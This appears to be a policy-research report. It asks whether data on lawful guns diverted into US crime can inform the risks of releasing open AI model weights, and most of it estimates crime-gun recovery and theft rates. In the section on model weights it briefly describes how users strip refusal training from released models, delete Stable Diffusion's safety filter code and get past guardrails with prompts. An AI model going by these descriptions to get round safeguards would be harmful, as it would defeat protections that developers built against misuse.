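# Gun diversion as a model for the misuse of open AI model weights

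## The comparison and its terms

Gun diversion is the movement of a firearm from lawful hands or lawful use into crime. Researchers have studied it at length in the United States, where most guns that police recover were factory-made and first sold by a federally licensed shop to a buyer who passed a background check.

Open-weight AI models raise a similar question. A developer trains a model at great expense and then posts it on the internet, where anyone can download it. Most people who download it have a lawful purpose, but a few do not. Criminologists can estimate how many lawfully sold guns end up in crime and by what routes. Whether their estimates can be applied to models depends on how people acquire guns and models.

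### How a gun is lawfully sold

The Gun Control Act of 1968 routes interstate commerce in guns through federally licensed businesses. A new gun normally goes from its maker or importer to a wholesaler, then to a retail shop, then to its first retail buyer. The shop is a licensed dealer, a US business that holds a federal licence to sell guns and must check its buyers. According to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that enforces these rules, a dealer must record every gun that comes in and goes out, and report multiple handgun sales and any gun missing from stock. The dealer must also open its records when police want a trace, which follows a recovered gun's serial number through business records to its first retail buyer. A dealer may not sell a handgun to anyone under 21 or a long gun to anyone under 18.

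A person buying a gun from a dealer certifies that the law allows the purchase. Since 1994 the Brady Act has also required the dealer to run a background check, now through a national system or a state equivalent. The check is meant to identify prohibited persons, people the law bars from having a gun, such as those with a felony conviction. Lying to the dealer is a crime, which makes straw purchases illegal. In a straw purchase, someone buys a gun from a dealer for another person while claiming to be the real buyer. Buying a gun as a genuine gift is legal, so a straw buyer can claim the gun was a gift.

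Federal law requires a licensed dealer to run a background check on a gun's first buyer, but that buyer can then sell the gun to a neighbour with no check or paperwork, though some states require more. He may not sell it across state lines or to someone he has reason to think is a prohibited person. He also may not buy and sell guns as a business without a licence, an offence known as unlicensed dealing. But under federal law, nobody checks for these violations at the time of a private sale. Federal law also does not require an owner to report a stolen gun.

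*Whose guns are stolen?* (Hemenway, Azrael and Miller, 2017) lists the ways people who would fail a background check can still get guns: straw purchases, gifts, sales without a check, and theft. It also describes a limit of the check itself, which many people with a known history of anger, violence or alcohol problems pass because nothing in that history legally bars them from having a gun.

### What counts as diversion

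Diversion here means the passage of a gun from lawful to unlawful possession or use, by any route. Diverted guns come from the lawful stock, meaning all guns held by people and businesses legally entitled to hold them. ATF's *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms* uses the word more narrowly, for movement "from legal markets to illegal markets". This report's definition is wider because it includes unlawful use, so it also covers a gun that its lawful owner uses in a crime.

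A man with a clean record buys a pistol from a licensed dealer, keeps it for two years, and then robs a shop with it. The robbery does not make the sale unlawful. The pistol never entered an illegal market, so it was not diverted in ATF's sense. In the wider sense, it was diverted when he used it in the robbery, though it never changed hands. Similarly, an owner who keeps his guns after a felony conviction comes to possess them unlawfully without any transfer. Either usage is defensible, but anyone counting diverted guns has to choose one, because the robber's pistol will appear among the crime guns regardless. A crime gun is one that police recover and that someone used, or may have used, in a crime, including illegal possession.

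ATF tries to distinguish a robber who uses his own pistol from one who uses someone else's. It treats it as a sign of trafficking when the person found with a gun is not its last known purchaser, or when the gun has a short time-to-crime, which is the time from its last known retail sale to its recovery by police. Neither sign proves trafficking on its own, because a private resale is often legal and a lawful buyer can commit a crime within a week of buying the gun.

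Loss needs separate treatment because a lost gun is not always diverted. A pistol that falls off a boat leaves the lawful stock without reaching anyone else, and it is diverted only if the wrong person finds it or the finder misuses it. Dealers reported more than 6,000 guns stolen in 2015 and another 8,000 lost, according to Hemenway and colleagues. Some of the "lost" guns were presumably unnoticed thefts and others bookkeeping errors, but it is impossible to tell from the totals how many.

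Trafficking is narrower than diversion. ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment* describes it as the intentional movement of guns into illegal markets for a criminal purpose. A burglar who steals a pistol and keeps it has diverted the gun but not trafficked it. ATF excluded such thefts from its survey of its own investigations unless someone later trafficked the guns.

A diverted gun may also pass through several owners. The last transfer is the transaction that gave the gun to the person who used it in a crime, which may not be the one that took it out of lawful hands. Hemenway and colleagues make this point about theft, noting that few criminals seem to steal the guns they use, but that those guns often first reached the illegal market through theft. A survey of prisoners about where they got their guns and a count of burglary reports can therefore both be accurate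 and still indicate very different sources for the same guns.

### Model weights and who may hold them

Model weights are the file of learned numbers that makes an AI model work. During training, a computer adjusts billions of these numbers until the model's outputs fit its developer's objective, and the final values determine how the model responds to what a user types. The weights' main function is to instruct a machine, and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, describes them as a list of numbers several gigabytes long that even a skilled engineer cannot read.

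Anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware, but for the largest models that hardware is expensive. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost about $200,000, not including servers. A small model derived from DeepSeek's R1 ran on a personal computer. Users can also rent hardware, which lets them start for less than the price of buying it.

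Developers give access to their models in three main ways. Hosted access means using a model that runs on a company's computers, without receiving its weights. The user works through a chat page or a programming interface, and the company can log requests, refuse them or close the account. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, suggest that companies could also screen customers against lists of known scammers or potential terrorists, much as a gun dealer screens buyers. The company also controls the guardrails, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests, though users sometimes get past them with prompts.

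A developer gives up that control by releasing an open-weight model, one whose weights it lets the public download. According to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, the developer can neither see what users do nor take the weights back. Deleting the file from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, does not remove the copies people have already made. The French company Mistral released one model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central host that anyone could order to stop. Users can also retrain a model to stop refusing requests, at far less cost than building one, and share the result, called an uncensored version. Anderljung and Hazell note that users could switch off the safety filter in early releases of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code.

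Gated release, which gives weights only to approved recipients, lies between open and closed release. NTIA's example is access for vetted researchers. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) objects to sorting models into "open" and "closed". Meta's Llama is hard to sort this way because Meta publishes the weights but requires a separate licence for companies with more than 700 million monthly users and forbids everyone else certain uses. NTIA warns that terms like these can be hard to enforce. They also mostly restrict what people do with the weights rather than who may have them.

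### Two meanings of "leak"

People say that weights "leak" when they spread beyond the people allowed to hold them. An approved researcher may post the file online, as someone did with Meta's LLaMA in 2023, or an intruder may copy it from the developer's servers. Gun vocabulary fits these cases fairly well. Approved recipients are like lawful owners, an intruder is like a burglar, and a person who obtains the file to pass it on is much like a straw purchaser.

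People also use "diversion" more loosely for cases where a malicious user, meaning someone who uses a model to commit or prepare a crime or other serious harm, uses weights that were public all along. In these cases the download was lawful. The user did not have to deceive a dealer or steal anything, and the law does not prohibit anyone from having the file. The user may have breached a licence, and may commit a serious crime with the model, but both concern use, so the possession half of the definition of diversion does not apply.

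The term "diversion" fits the misuse of public weights badly, because the nearest gun case is a man who robs a shop with his own pistol. Gun research is hard to apply here, since the channels it describes in most detail (theft, straw purchase, and illegal resale) are all ways for a gun to change hands. "Misuse" is a plainer word for what happens with public weights. Anderljung and Hazell define it as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes".

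Someone who misuses a released model might have done the same harm with a search engine or a hosted chatbot, so the release did not necessarily cause it. Marginal risk accounts for this by counting only the harm a release adds beyond what malicious users could do with other available tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records broad agreement that this is the right measure for open weights. It also points out that once weights are public, no one can recall every copy or ensure that every copy gets a safety update.

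### Earlier comparisons of AI with guns

Several writers have compared AI to guns, usually in a paragraph or so, and drawn opposite conclusions. Lee (2025) calls for national licensing above a safety threshold in *Should We Treat Open-Source AI Like Digital Firearms?*, a short forum post that drew no replies. Lee's reason is that the authorities can track, license and take back a gun but cannot take back a released model.

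In *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble* (2026), David Wroe, a fellow at an Australian security think tank, criticizes Mark Zuckerberg's claim that a balance of power, with advanced AI in very many hands, would keep people safe. He likens it to the saying that only a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. In the full text, republished by Open Forum as *Balance of terror*, he concedes that AI is much more than a weapon but argues that this is all the more reason for care.

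Gun-rights writers also make the comparison, but to argue against government control of AI. Open Source Defense's *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment* appeared in the summer of 2026, after users had lost access to Anthropic's Fable model for 20 days. The newsletter accepts that AI is dangerous but denies that this justifies government control. It argues that the constitutional right to bear arms rests on spreading dangerous technology widely and trusting the good effects to outweigh the bad, and that AI should be treated the same way. Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind* attacks a campaign group's proposal to license advanced AI development. It argues that bans can hold back large companies for a while but not hobbyists once computing gets cheap, and cites 3D-printed guns as the precedent. This argument is mainly about who can build a model and applies only indirectly to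 who can copy one.

*AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke* defends open models as equalisers between individuals and institutions with far greater resources. In *The Right to Bear Technology*, the investor Katherine Boyle (2025) writes that guns and technology "are cut from the same cloth", but she means technology in general.

These arguments are about rights and who should hold power. Wroe alludes to gun-death statistics, but nobody seems to have used data on how guns flow into crime to ask whether model weights would follow the same pattern.

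### The argument in five premises

Such an argument has to be put together from parts, and the wording below is a reconstruction that none of these writers has endorsed.

1. Crime guns mostly begin in lawful hands.
2. Researchers can state the share that leaks as a rate.
3. The leak runs through a few identifiable channels.
4. Released weights leak through like channels at like rates.
5. Narrowing a channel reduces misuse.

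The claim about lawful origins used to be stronger. In 2017, Hemenway and colleagues wrote that virtually every American gun starts out legal, and ATF had said the same of crime guns in 2000. ATF has since withdrawn the statement because of privately made firearms, which individuals make from parts or a kit, or with a 3D printer, usually without a serial number. *The Supply Side of Violence*, by the gun-control group Everytown, cites ATF's count of 92,702 privately made firearms recovered between 2017 and 2023. ATF's trace data for 2017 to 2021 alone cover more than 1.9 million crime guns. The claim that crime guns mostly start out legal therefore seems safe for the country as a whole, though less so for some cities.

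A diversion rate is the share of lawfully held guns that are later used in crime. It is hard to interpret unless the period and denominator are stated. One gun in a hundred per year is a much higher rate than one in a hundred over a gun's lifetime. The numerator is also hard to measure. ATF cautions that police do not trace every gun used in crime, that some traced guns were never used in a crime, and that traced guns are not a random sample.

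ATF investigators found unlicensed dealing in about four in ten trafficking cases, and straw purchasing in about the same share. These figures count the cases ATF took on, and the share of guns that moved through each channel may be different.

The earlier premises concern only guns. The fourth compares guns with model weights, so gun data alone cannot establish it. It makes two claims, that weights spread by the same routes as guns and that they do so at similar rates. The first might be true even if the second is false. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the comparison, drawn from export control. Restrictions work reasonably well on physical, traceable objects, but weights circulate as files that anyone can copy.

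The last premise is causal, and it could fail even if the other four held, because people shut out of one channel may use another. It also depends on how much legitimate use is lost. Anderljung and Hazell argue that nearly every restriction on misuse also hinders legitimate use, and that a good one reduces the harm much more than the benefit. A background check might do that because it screens buyers individually. Withholding weights from the public excludes hospital researchers along with fraudsters. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system as the remedy, with open release for models that pass concrete safety tests and delay for those that do not. Unlike a gun dealer's check, this system screens models for danger rather than screening the people who want them.

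## How much of the lawful gun stock reaches crime

Police in the United States recovered 515,121 crime guns in 2023 and submitted them for tracing, according to ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*. That is about one for every 760 guns in the country, but about one for every 32 new guns that enter the market in a typical recent year. Researchers who followed handguns sold in California found that police there later recovered about one in 112. The figures differ so much because they come from three different rates:

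- The stock rate is a year's recoveries divided by all the guns in civilian hands. It gives the chance that an average gun becomes a crime gun in a single year.
- The cohort rate starts from a group of guns that dealers sold and gives the share that police had recovered by some later date.
- The flow rate is a year's recoveries divided by the number of new guns entering the market in a year. Under certain assumptions, it approximates the chance that a gun becomes a crime gun at any point in its life.

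### The stock rate

The United States has no national gun registry, so researchers have to estimate the stock. They usually take the production figures that licensed makers report to ATF, add imports and subtract exports. The Trace (2023), a news outlet that covers gun violence, did this and counted more than 465 million guns produced for the American market since 1899. That total includes many guns that have since rusted away, broken, been destroyed by police or been smuggled abroad.

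In the 1990s, Philip Cook, a professor of public policy at Duke University, assumed that 1% of the gun stock disappears each year. He told The Trace that he had struggled with the number. He knew it was not zero and thought it unlikely to be as high as 5%. A rate of 1% gave a total that matched what gun owners reported in his survey. Applying that rate from 1946 onwards removed 112 million guns from the count and left about 352 million. In early 2025, The Trace updated the count to 512 million guns produced and about 392 million still in circulation.

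The attrition rate is the weakest part of this estimate. It removes 120 million guns based on what Cook called a "what if" calculation. Deborah Azrael, a public health researcher at Harvard, has questioned whether the rate should be lower now that so many guns are new. Unreported production matters much less. About 30% of active licensed makers failed to file reports between 2016 and 2020, but most of them were small, and the economist Jurgen Brauer put the missing guns for 2001 to 2010 at under 1% of the official total. Azrael also points out that ATF's figures treat every gun shipped to a dealer as sold. This is a problem for estimates of household ownership, but not for the lawful stock, which includes dealers' unsold guns. The estimate also includes guns already in unlawful hands, because nobody knows how many to subtract.

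*Armed American Citizens Own Over 500 Million Guns!* (America's 1st Freedom, 2026) reports a higher figure of 506.1 million from the NSSF, the gun industry's trade association. The NSSF adds domestic sales to imports and apparently doesn't subtract guns that have broken or disappeared, so its total is better treated as an upper limit.

The survey estimate of the gun stock is much lower than The Trace's production count mostly because it is for an earlier date. Azrael, Hepburn and colleagues, in *The Stock and Flow of U.S. Firearms* (2017), estimated that there were about 265 million guns in 2015, of which 113 million were handguns. ATF's *Firearms Commerce in the United States* (2024) shows about 127 million guns added between 2016 and 2023, after exports. Adding these to the survey figure, and removing 1% a year, gives about 368 million at the end of 2023. The Small Arms Survey, a research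 project in Geneva, had a somewhat higher estimate for 2017 of about 394 million, or 46% of the world's 857 million civilian guns, according to the World Economic Forum's *There are more guns than people in the US* (2018).

Dividing each of the more current estimates into the 2023 recoveries gives the following stock rates.

| Stock estimate | Guns | Stock rate, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Azrael and colleagues, brought forward to 2023 | 368 million | 0.14% a year |
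| The Trace | 392 million | 0.13% a year |
| NSSF, with no attrition | 506 million | 0.10% a year |

Estimates of the stock differ by nearly 140 million guns, but this does not change the rate very much. The type of gun makes a bigger difference. Pistols and revolvers were about 82% of the crime guns traced in 2022 and 2023, though they are probably less than half of the stock. Updating the survey's handgun figure in the same way gives about 174 million handguns and a stock rate of roughly 0.24% a year. The rate for all other guns is about 0.05%, so the national average of 0.13% is a poor estimate for either group.

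The rate has also risen. Recoveries submitted for tracing grew by 52% between 2017 and 2023, while the stock grew by just over a quarter on the updated survey estimate. Some of the increase may come from police tracing more of the guns they find. Tracing seems to have levelled off since 2023, when ATF received 654,064 trace requests. It received 654,879 in the 2025 fiscal year. These totals are larger than 515,121 because they include requests from foreign police and guns recovered in earlier years.

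ATF traced 411,207 of the 515,121 guns, about 80%, to a retail buyer. The rest cannot be shown to have started in lawful hands, and excluding them lowers the stock rate to about 0.10%. The true rate for lawfully sold guns is probably between 0.10% and 0.13%, because the untraced guns can include both privately made firearms and ordinary guns with missing records.

### The cohort rate in California

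Researchers cannot learn from the stock rate what happens to a particular gun after its sale. For that they need records of both sales and recoveries, and California's are unusually good. State law requires almost every transfer, including private sales, to go through a licensed dealer, who reports it to the state. The state holds these records for handguns from 1996 and for long guns from 2014. Since the early 2000s, it has also required police to report every crime gun they recover.

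Robinson, McCort and colleagues (2024), in *Purchaser, firearm, and retailer characteristics associated with crime gun recovery*, linked the two sets of records. They followed each gun from its first recorded sale until police recovered it in a crime, a police agency destroyed it, or the study ended in 2021. Their data covered 4,288,741 different handguns and 2,665,669 different long guns. Police recovered 38,441 of the handguns in crimes between 2010 and 2021, and 6,806 of the long guns between 2014 and 2021. (Elsewhere the paper has 38,462 and 6,883, a difference too small to matter here.)

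The paper gives these recoveries as 0.80% of handguns and 0.24% of long guns. But the percentages depend on whether the denominator is guns or transactions, because a pistol that one owner sells to another appears twice in the transaction records.

| | Recovered | Share of transactions | Share of different guns | Share in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 38,441 | 0.73% of 5,247,348 | 0.90% of 4,288,741 | 0.80% |
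| Long guns | 6,806 | 0.24% of 2,868,713 | 0.26% of 2,665,669 | 0.24% |

The published figure for long guns is a share of transactions. The one for handguns doesn't match the share calculated from either transactions or individual guns. The right denominator for the share of guns that reaches crime is the number of individual guns, which gives 0.90% and 0.26%.

Both rates count only recoveries from 2010 onward, so neither is a lifetime rate. A handgun sold in 1996 had already been in circulation for 14 years when the count began, and one sold in 2020 had less than two years to be recovered. Robinson and colleagues started the count in 2010 because the state only has to keep recovery records for ten years. They left out 12,667 handguns that police had recovered in crimes or destroyed before then. If all of those were crime guns, including them would raise the handgun rate to about 1.2%.

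*Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* (Laqueur, McCort and colleagues, 2023) gives a larger reason to think that 0.90% is too low. It used the same state records and covered all 381,213 crime guns in them from 2010 to 2021. About 70% were handguns, or roughly 267,000. In most years, between 40% and 43% of the recovered handguns had a California sale record, but the share fell to 33% in 2020 and 28% in 2021. Even if it had been 28% throughout, about 75,000 handguns would have had a sale record, nearly twice as many as Robinson and colleagues counted. At 43%, the number would be about 115,000.

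The exclusions that Robinson and colleagues list do not look large enough to explain the gap. The median handgun in their count was recovered about two years after its last recorded sale, compared with nearly 13 years in the count by Laqueur and colleagues. This difference suggests that the linked study picked up mostly recent sales. Dividing the larger counts by the same 4.29 million handguns would give a cohort rate of between 1.7% and 2.7%. This rough calculation combines figures from two papers, but it is a good reason to treat 0.90% as a minimum.

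### Which guns were likelier to turn up

Robinson and colleagues also estimated which features of a gun, its buyer and its dealer were associated with the gun's recovery in a crime. They report hazard ratios, where a ratio of 2 means that, at any given time, a gun with the feature is twice as likely to be recovered in a crime as an otherwise similar gun without it.

A report of theft was by far the strongest predictor that a gun would turn up in crime. Handguns reported stolen had a hazard ratio of 8.93, and those reported lost had a ratio of 2.99. For long guns, the ratios were 17.43 and 6.31. Cheap handguns were 1.71 times as likely to turn up in crime as other handguns, and large-calibre handguns were 1.28 times as likely as small-calibre ones.

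Each additional ten years of a buyer's age lowered the hazard by about 29%. All the buyers had passed a background check, but many had arrest records. An arrest in the previous ten years for a major violent crime, a major property crime or a gun-related crime roughly doubled the hazard, and an arrest for alcohol intoxication nearly doubled it. The hazard was about a third higher for a buyer's first handgun purchase and for purchases by women. Earlier researchers have taken a female buyer as a possible sign of straw purchasing.

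Handguns bought by Black purchasers had 3.72 times the hazard of those bought by white purchasers. Robinson and colleagues caution that they cannot separate differences in behaviour from differences in how closely police watch and search people. Most of the associations with buyer characteristics shrank or disappeared for guns the buyer had reported lost, stolen or otherwise gone, as expected if someone else then had them. For these guns, the ratio for Black purchasers fell to 1.19.

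The hazard also varied by dealer. It was higher for guns from shops where more buyers failed the background check, or where more of the previous year's sales had quickly become crime guns. It was lower for guns from shops that sold more than a fifth of their guns to police. Laqueur and colleagues found that at the tenth of California dealers with the most crime-gun sales, an average of 2.4% of sales were of guns that police later recovered in crime, while the tenth with the fewest had no such sales.

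These ratios are relative, and most guns in the risky groups are still never recovered. Doubling a rate of 0.90% leaves more than 98 guns in 100 unrecovered. A rule based on buyers' arrest records would therefore stop many purchases for each gun it kept out of crime.

### The flow rate as a lifetime rate

Researchers would have to follow every gun for decades to measure a national lifetime rate directly. The flow rate estimates it more simply, by dividing one year's recoveries by the average number of guns made or imported per year. ATF's *Firearm Thefts and Losses Updates and New Analysis* gives averages of 10.8 million guns made and 5.9 million imported each year from 2017 to 2023. Dividing the 515,121 recoveries in 2023 by the combined 16.7 million gives 3.1%.

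Dividing a year's recoveries by that year's new guns can give the lifetime recovery rate, even though most recovered guns are not new. Suppose that 10 million guns enter the market every year, and that police recover 1% of them in the year of sale, 1% in each of the next two years, and none after that. The lifetime rate is 3%. In any one year, police recover 100,000 guns from that year's sales and 100,000 from each of the previous two years' sales. The total is 300,000, which is 3% of the 10 million new guns.

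In general, if N guns enter each year and p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances that police first recover a gun at each age, then

recoveries in a year = N × (p₀ + p₁ + p₂ + …)

The sum in brackets is the lifetime chance of recovery, so dividing by N gives the lifetime rate. Life expectancy is calculated similarly, by combining this year's death rates at every age into a figure for one imaginary person. The formula holds only if N and the chance of recovery at each age stay constant and each gun is counted only once.

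The American market grew from about 5.3 million guns made or imported in 2000 to 23.9 million in 2021, according to ATF's *Firearm Commerce Updates and New Analysis*. This growth makes the flow rate lower than the lifetime rate, because older crime guns come from years when fewer guns entered the market. If 6 million guns had entered the market in the example two years ago, 8 million last year and 10 million this year, police would recover 240,000 this year. The flow rate would be 2.4%, though the lifetime rate would still be 3%.

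The market shrank after 2021, which raises the ratio instead. Recoveries in 2023 included many guns from the buying surge of 2020 and 2021, since about half of the traced guns were last sold at retail less than three years earlier. Dividing the 2023 recoveries by the roughly 15.2 million guns that entered the market that year, net of exports, gives 3.4%, compared with 2.3% when dividing by the 22.7 million that entered in 2021.

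The 3.1% was also calculated from a high year for recoveries and a seven-year average for new guns. Police recovered and submitted an average of about 423,000 crime guns a year from 2017 to 2023, and using that average instead lowers the rate to 2.5%.

Exports have a much smaller effect. ATF's production figures include guns made for sale abroad, which can't become American crime guns unless someone brings them back. Exports averaged about half a million a year over the same period, and subtracting them raises the rate from 3.1% to 3.2%. ATF also counts bare frames and receivers, the core parts that guns are built around, as firearms. Makers reported about 30,000 items in this "miscellaneous" category in 2000 and 2 million in 2022. If some of these never become working guns, the denominator is too big and the rate is too low.

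The flow rate and the stock rate have the same numerator, so they are not independent evidence. The flow rate is about 23 times the stock rate because the stock is about 23 times the annual inflow. The California records are a better check. The linked study's 0.90% is far below 3%, but that study follows guns for only part of their lifetimes. The fuller count of recoveries gives a rough figure of 1.7% to 2.7%, which is much closer. A national lifetime rate of 2% to 3% seems a reasonable working estimate, with a higher rate for handguns and a lower one for long guns.

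### What the recoveries leave out

All three rates count only guns that police found. They leave out a pistol that a man throws in a river after shooting someone, and a gun that a drug dealer carries for years without being searched. The rates therefore understate how many guns reach criminals, and nobody knows by how much.

The California cohort rate also misses guns that leave the state. Nationally, about 28% of crime guns traced to a buyer between 2017 and 2023 were recovered outside the state where a dealer sold them. If the same were true of guns sold in California, the rate would rise from 0.90% to about 1.25%. The real adjustment is probably smaller, because states with strict gun laws tend to receive crime guns from states with looser ones. In ATF's *Firearms Trace Data* for California in 2024, only 19,695 of the 35,269 guns with a known source state came from California. Arizona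 was the next largest source, with 4,266.

Guns moving between states do not affect the national rates, but those rates can leave out guns used in crime abroad. A gun smuggled to Mexico may become a crime gun there without being counted among the 515,121. ATF also traced 20,072 crime guns recovered in 65 foreign countries between 2019 and 2023 to legal American exports. That equals 0.8% of the guns exported in those years, although some of the recovered guns must have been exported earlier, and the count depends on foreign police requesting traces.

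Tracing within the United States is also selective, so a department that starts tracing every gun will seem to have a sudden increase in crime guns. This is less of a problem in California because reporting is compulsory there. From 2010 to 2021, handgun recoveries in the state nearly doubled while long-gun recoveries stayed flat. Laqueur and colleagues take this as some assurance that better reporting did not cause the rise.

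### Possession and violent crime

The numerator also includes some guns with no recorded link to a shooting. Of the 56,283 guns in ATF's California figures for 2024, police listed 23,397 under possession of a weapon and 2,843 as found. Only 1,036 were connected to a homicide and 1,387 to an aggravated assault. In other places the categories are too vague to use. In ATF's *Firearms Trace Data* for the District of Columbia, police listed 1,891 of the 2,878 guns for the same year only as "Firearm Under Investigation".

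The California data separate violent crime from other offences more clearly. Robinson and colleagues connected 24,441 of the recovered handguns to weapon offences, such as illegal carrying, possession or sale, and 3,935 to violent crimes, including homicide, robbery, assault and threats. The rest were connected to other offences. About 0.09% of handguns in the cohort, or one in 1,090, were therefore connected to violent crime, compared with 0.90% for crime of any kind. If the same proportions held nationally, a lifetime rate of 3% for all crime would imply about 0.3% for violent crime. This estimate is rough because the violent share depends on how actively local police look for illegal guns. In California, recoveries for weapon offences roughly doubled between 2010 and 2021, to nearly 30,000 a year, while those for violent crime rose from about 1,600 to 2,300.

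Possession cases still belong in a measure of diversion, and police may have seized some of those guns before anyone could use them. But the violent-crime rate suits a comparison with AI models better, because anyone may lawfully hold public weights and only harmful use counts as misuse. Violent crime accounts for about a tenth of the recovered handguns in the California study.

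## Guns stolen from owners and dealers

Private owners, dealers and shippers in the United States reported 1,062,970 guns stolen between 2019 and 2023, according to ATF's *Firearm Thefts and Losses*. About 95% of them belonged to private citizens. Thieves took 28,971, about 3%, from licensed dealers, and 20,035 went missing in shipments between states. Burglars who broke into gun shops took about 15 guns on average in 2023, while most thefts from private owners involve a single gun. But dealers reported only 841 thefts of any kind that year, compared with 159,344 reported by private owners.

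Thefts total about 213,000 guns a year, or 0.05% of a stock of roughly 392 million. That is equal to about two-fifths of the number of crime guns that police recovered in 2023 (515,121). Theft could therefore supply a large share of crime guns, or a small one if most stolen guns never turn up in a crime.

About 83% of the guns stolen from private owners were handguns, almost the same as the handgun share of crime guns and far above their share of the overall gun stock. We would expect this if theft supplied guns for crime, but also if thieves and armed criminals both preferred handguns.

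### Lost guns and stolen guns

Dealers reported 39,873 guns lost over the same five years, more than they reported stolen. ATF counts a gun as lost when a dealer has a record of receiving it but can't account for it. Recovery figures give an idea of how many of these losses were unnoticed thefts.

Dealers reported 11,733 guns stolen in 2022 and 2023, and police had recovered 4,091 of them, or 35%, by the end of 2023. Dealers also reported 21,213 guns lost, of which police recovered 546, or 2.6%. If police recovered guns from unnoticed thefts as often as guns reported stolen, unnoticed thefts would make up only about 7% of the losses. Most of the other losses are probably paperwork errors, such as a lawful sale that someone forgot to record.

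### Thefts that owners do not report

ATF's count of private thefts depends on owners reporting them to the police. Only 15 states required owners to do so as of 2022, and a federal survey in 2016 indicated that about 75% of private gun thefts were reported. Police also need a serial number to enter a stolen gun in the FBI's national database, and The Trace (2017), in an investigation with NBC television stations, found that many owners don't know theirs. It also cited surveys of gun owners that put the true number of stolen guns above 350,000 a year.

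A more recent survey, *Gun theft from private citizens in the US 2020–2024* (Hemenway, Miller and colleagues, 2026), gives a lower figure. Of the 4,043 gun owners surveyed, 47 said someone had stolen a gun from them in the past five years. Weighted to match the adult population, the answers give an estimate of 1.4% of owners (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 1.8%). That is about 1 million people over five years, or 200,000 a year.

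About 68% of the victims said they had told the police, which implies roughly 136,000 reports a year. Police actually recorded about 168,000 private thefts a year from 2019 to 2023, which is compatible with the survey because the top of its interval would give about 178,000 reports. There is no sign in the survey that a huge number of thefts are missing from police records. Dividing the 203,000 privately owned guns reported stolen each year by a reporting rate of 68% to 75% gives 270,000 to 300,000 guns, which seems a reasonable estimate of the true total.

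With only 47 cases, small errors matter. If one owner in 200 wrongly answered yes, perhaps by counting a theft from six years ago, about 20 of those cases would be false. The survey also missed victims who no longer own a gun. An earlier survey (Hemenway et al., 2017) found that 2.4% of owners had had a gun stolen in five years, with an average of 1.5 guns per theft. Its interval, 1.6% to 3.6%, overlaps with the new survey's, so the apparent fall may be due to chance.

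Both surveys found much the same risk factors. In the newer one, 2.9% of owners who had carried a loaded handgun in the previous month reported a theft, compared with 0.8% of those who had not. The figure was 4.1% for owners who kept a gun in a car and 1.2% for those who did not. It was 2.3% for owners with at least one gun loaded and unlocked at home, and 0.6% for those who kept every gun unloaded and locked. These differences are imprecise. For example, the odds of theft might be anywhere from 1.4 to 9.2 times as high for owners who kept a gun in a car. Owners also reported their present habits, so the survey can't show that the stolen gun was the one left loaded and unlocked.

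### From burglaries to parked cars

Thieves increasingly take guns from vehicles. *Trends in Gun Theft* (Azrael and Parker, 2025) used reports from 2,098 police agencies covering about a quarter of the population. Between 2018 and 2022, the rate of gun thefts from vehicles rose by 31%, from 28 to 37 per 100,000 people, while the rate in burglaries fell by 40%, from 21 to 13. The overall rate hardly changed. By 2022, thefts from vehicles made up about 40% of all gun thefts, burglaries 14%, and other kinds of crime the rest.

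These figures count incidents rather than guns, because agencies don't have to record how many guns a thief took. An older estimate from the Bureau of Justice Statistics counts guns, and it found that burglars took 172,000 of the about 232,000 guns stolen each year between 2005 and 2010. Burglary makes up a larger share of thefts when the count is of guns, because 39% of burglaries with a gun theft involved more than one gun.

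Estimates of the share of gun thefts that are from vehicles vary widely. Everytown puts it at over half in 2022, while only 15% of the victims in the 2024 survey said the theft was from their own car. The survey figure rests on about seven people, so Everytown's police data are more reliable.

The shift makes guns easier for thieves to find. Instead of entering a house, a thief can try the doors of every car outside a stadium, where some owners will have left pistols they couldn't take inside. In the agencies that Azrael and Parker studied, a gun was stolen in 9% of vehicle break-ins in 2022. The figure was more than 20% in Memphis, Milwaukee and Detroit.

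### What happens to stolen guns

California links its records of gun thefts, sales and recoveries, so researchers can track guns after they are stolen. Owners reported 126,941 guns stolen from 2010 to 2021. Laqueur and colleagues found that police had recovered only 15% of them by the end of that period. Half of those recoveries came within 257 days of the theft, so a gun still missing after several years will probably never be recovered.

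Few of the other 85% went back into lawful trade. California records nearly every legal gun transfer, and only 1.3% of the stolen guns had a later record of legal sale. Nobody knows how many of the rest were stored or discarded, how many have left the state, and how many are held by criminals whom police have not caught with them.

The national recovery rate is higher, at about 30%. Police recovered 307,470 of the guns that private owners reported stolen between 2019 and 2023, even though guns stolen in late 2023 had little time to turn up. ATF's figures for California alone give about 16%, close to the result from the state's own records. Part of the difference between states must come from record-keeping. The same tables show 40 recoveries from roughly 6,100 stolen guns in Wisconsin, which is hard to believe when neighbouring Michigan recovered 29%.

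Stolen guns rarely travel far. About 92% of the stolen guns that were recovered were found in the state where they were stolen, although many had moved between cities. Laqueur and colleagues found that guns stolen in Irvine often turned up in Los Angeles, and guns stolen in Chula Vista often turned up in San Diego.

### How many crime guns had been stolen

About 8% of the 381,213 crime guns that police recovered in California from 2010 to 2021 had already been reported stolen. The share reached 15% to 17% in some years in San Francisco and Sacramento and was between 5% and 10% in Los Angeles and San Diego.

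The share was even lower in Chicago. Philip Cook compared guns reported stolen to the city's police with the guns they recovered, and Medical Xpress' *What happens to stolen guns?* (2018) summarizes the result. In 2016, 84 of more than 5,600 recovered guns (1.5%) matched a theft report. Only 53% of theft reports included the maker and serial number needed for a match. If police recover guns with incomplete reports just as often as the others, about 2.8% of recovered guns had been reported stolen (1.5% divided by 0.53).

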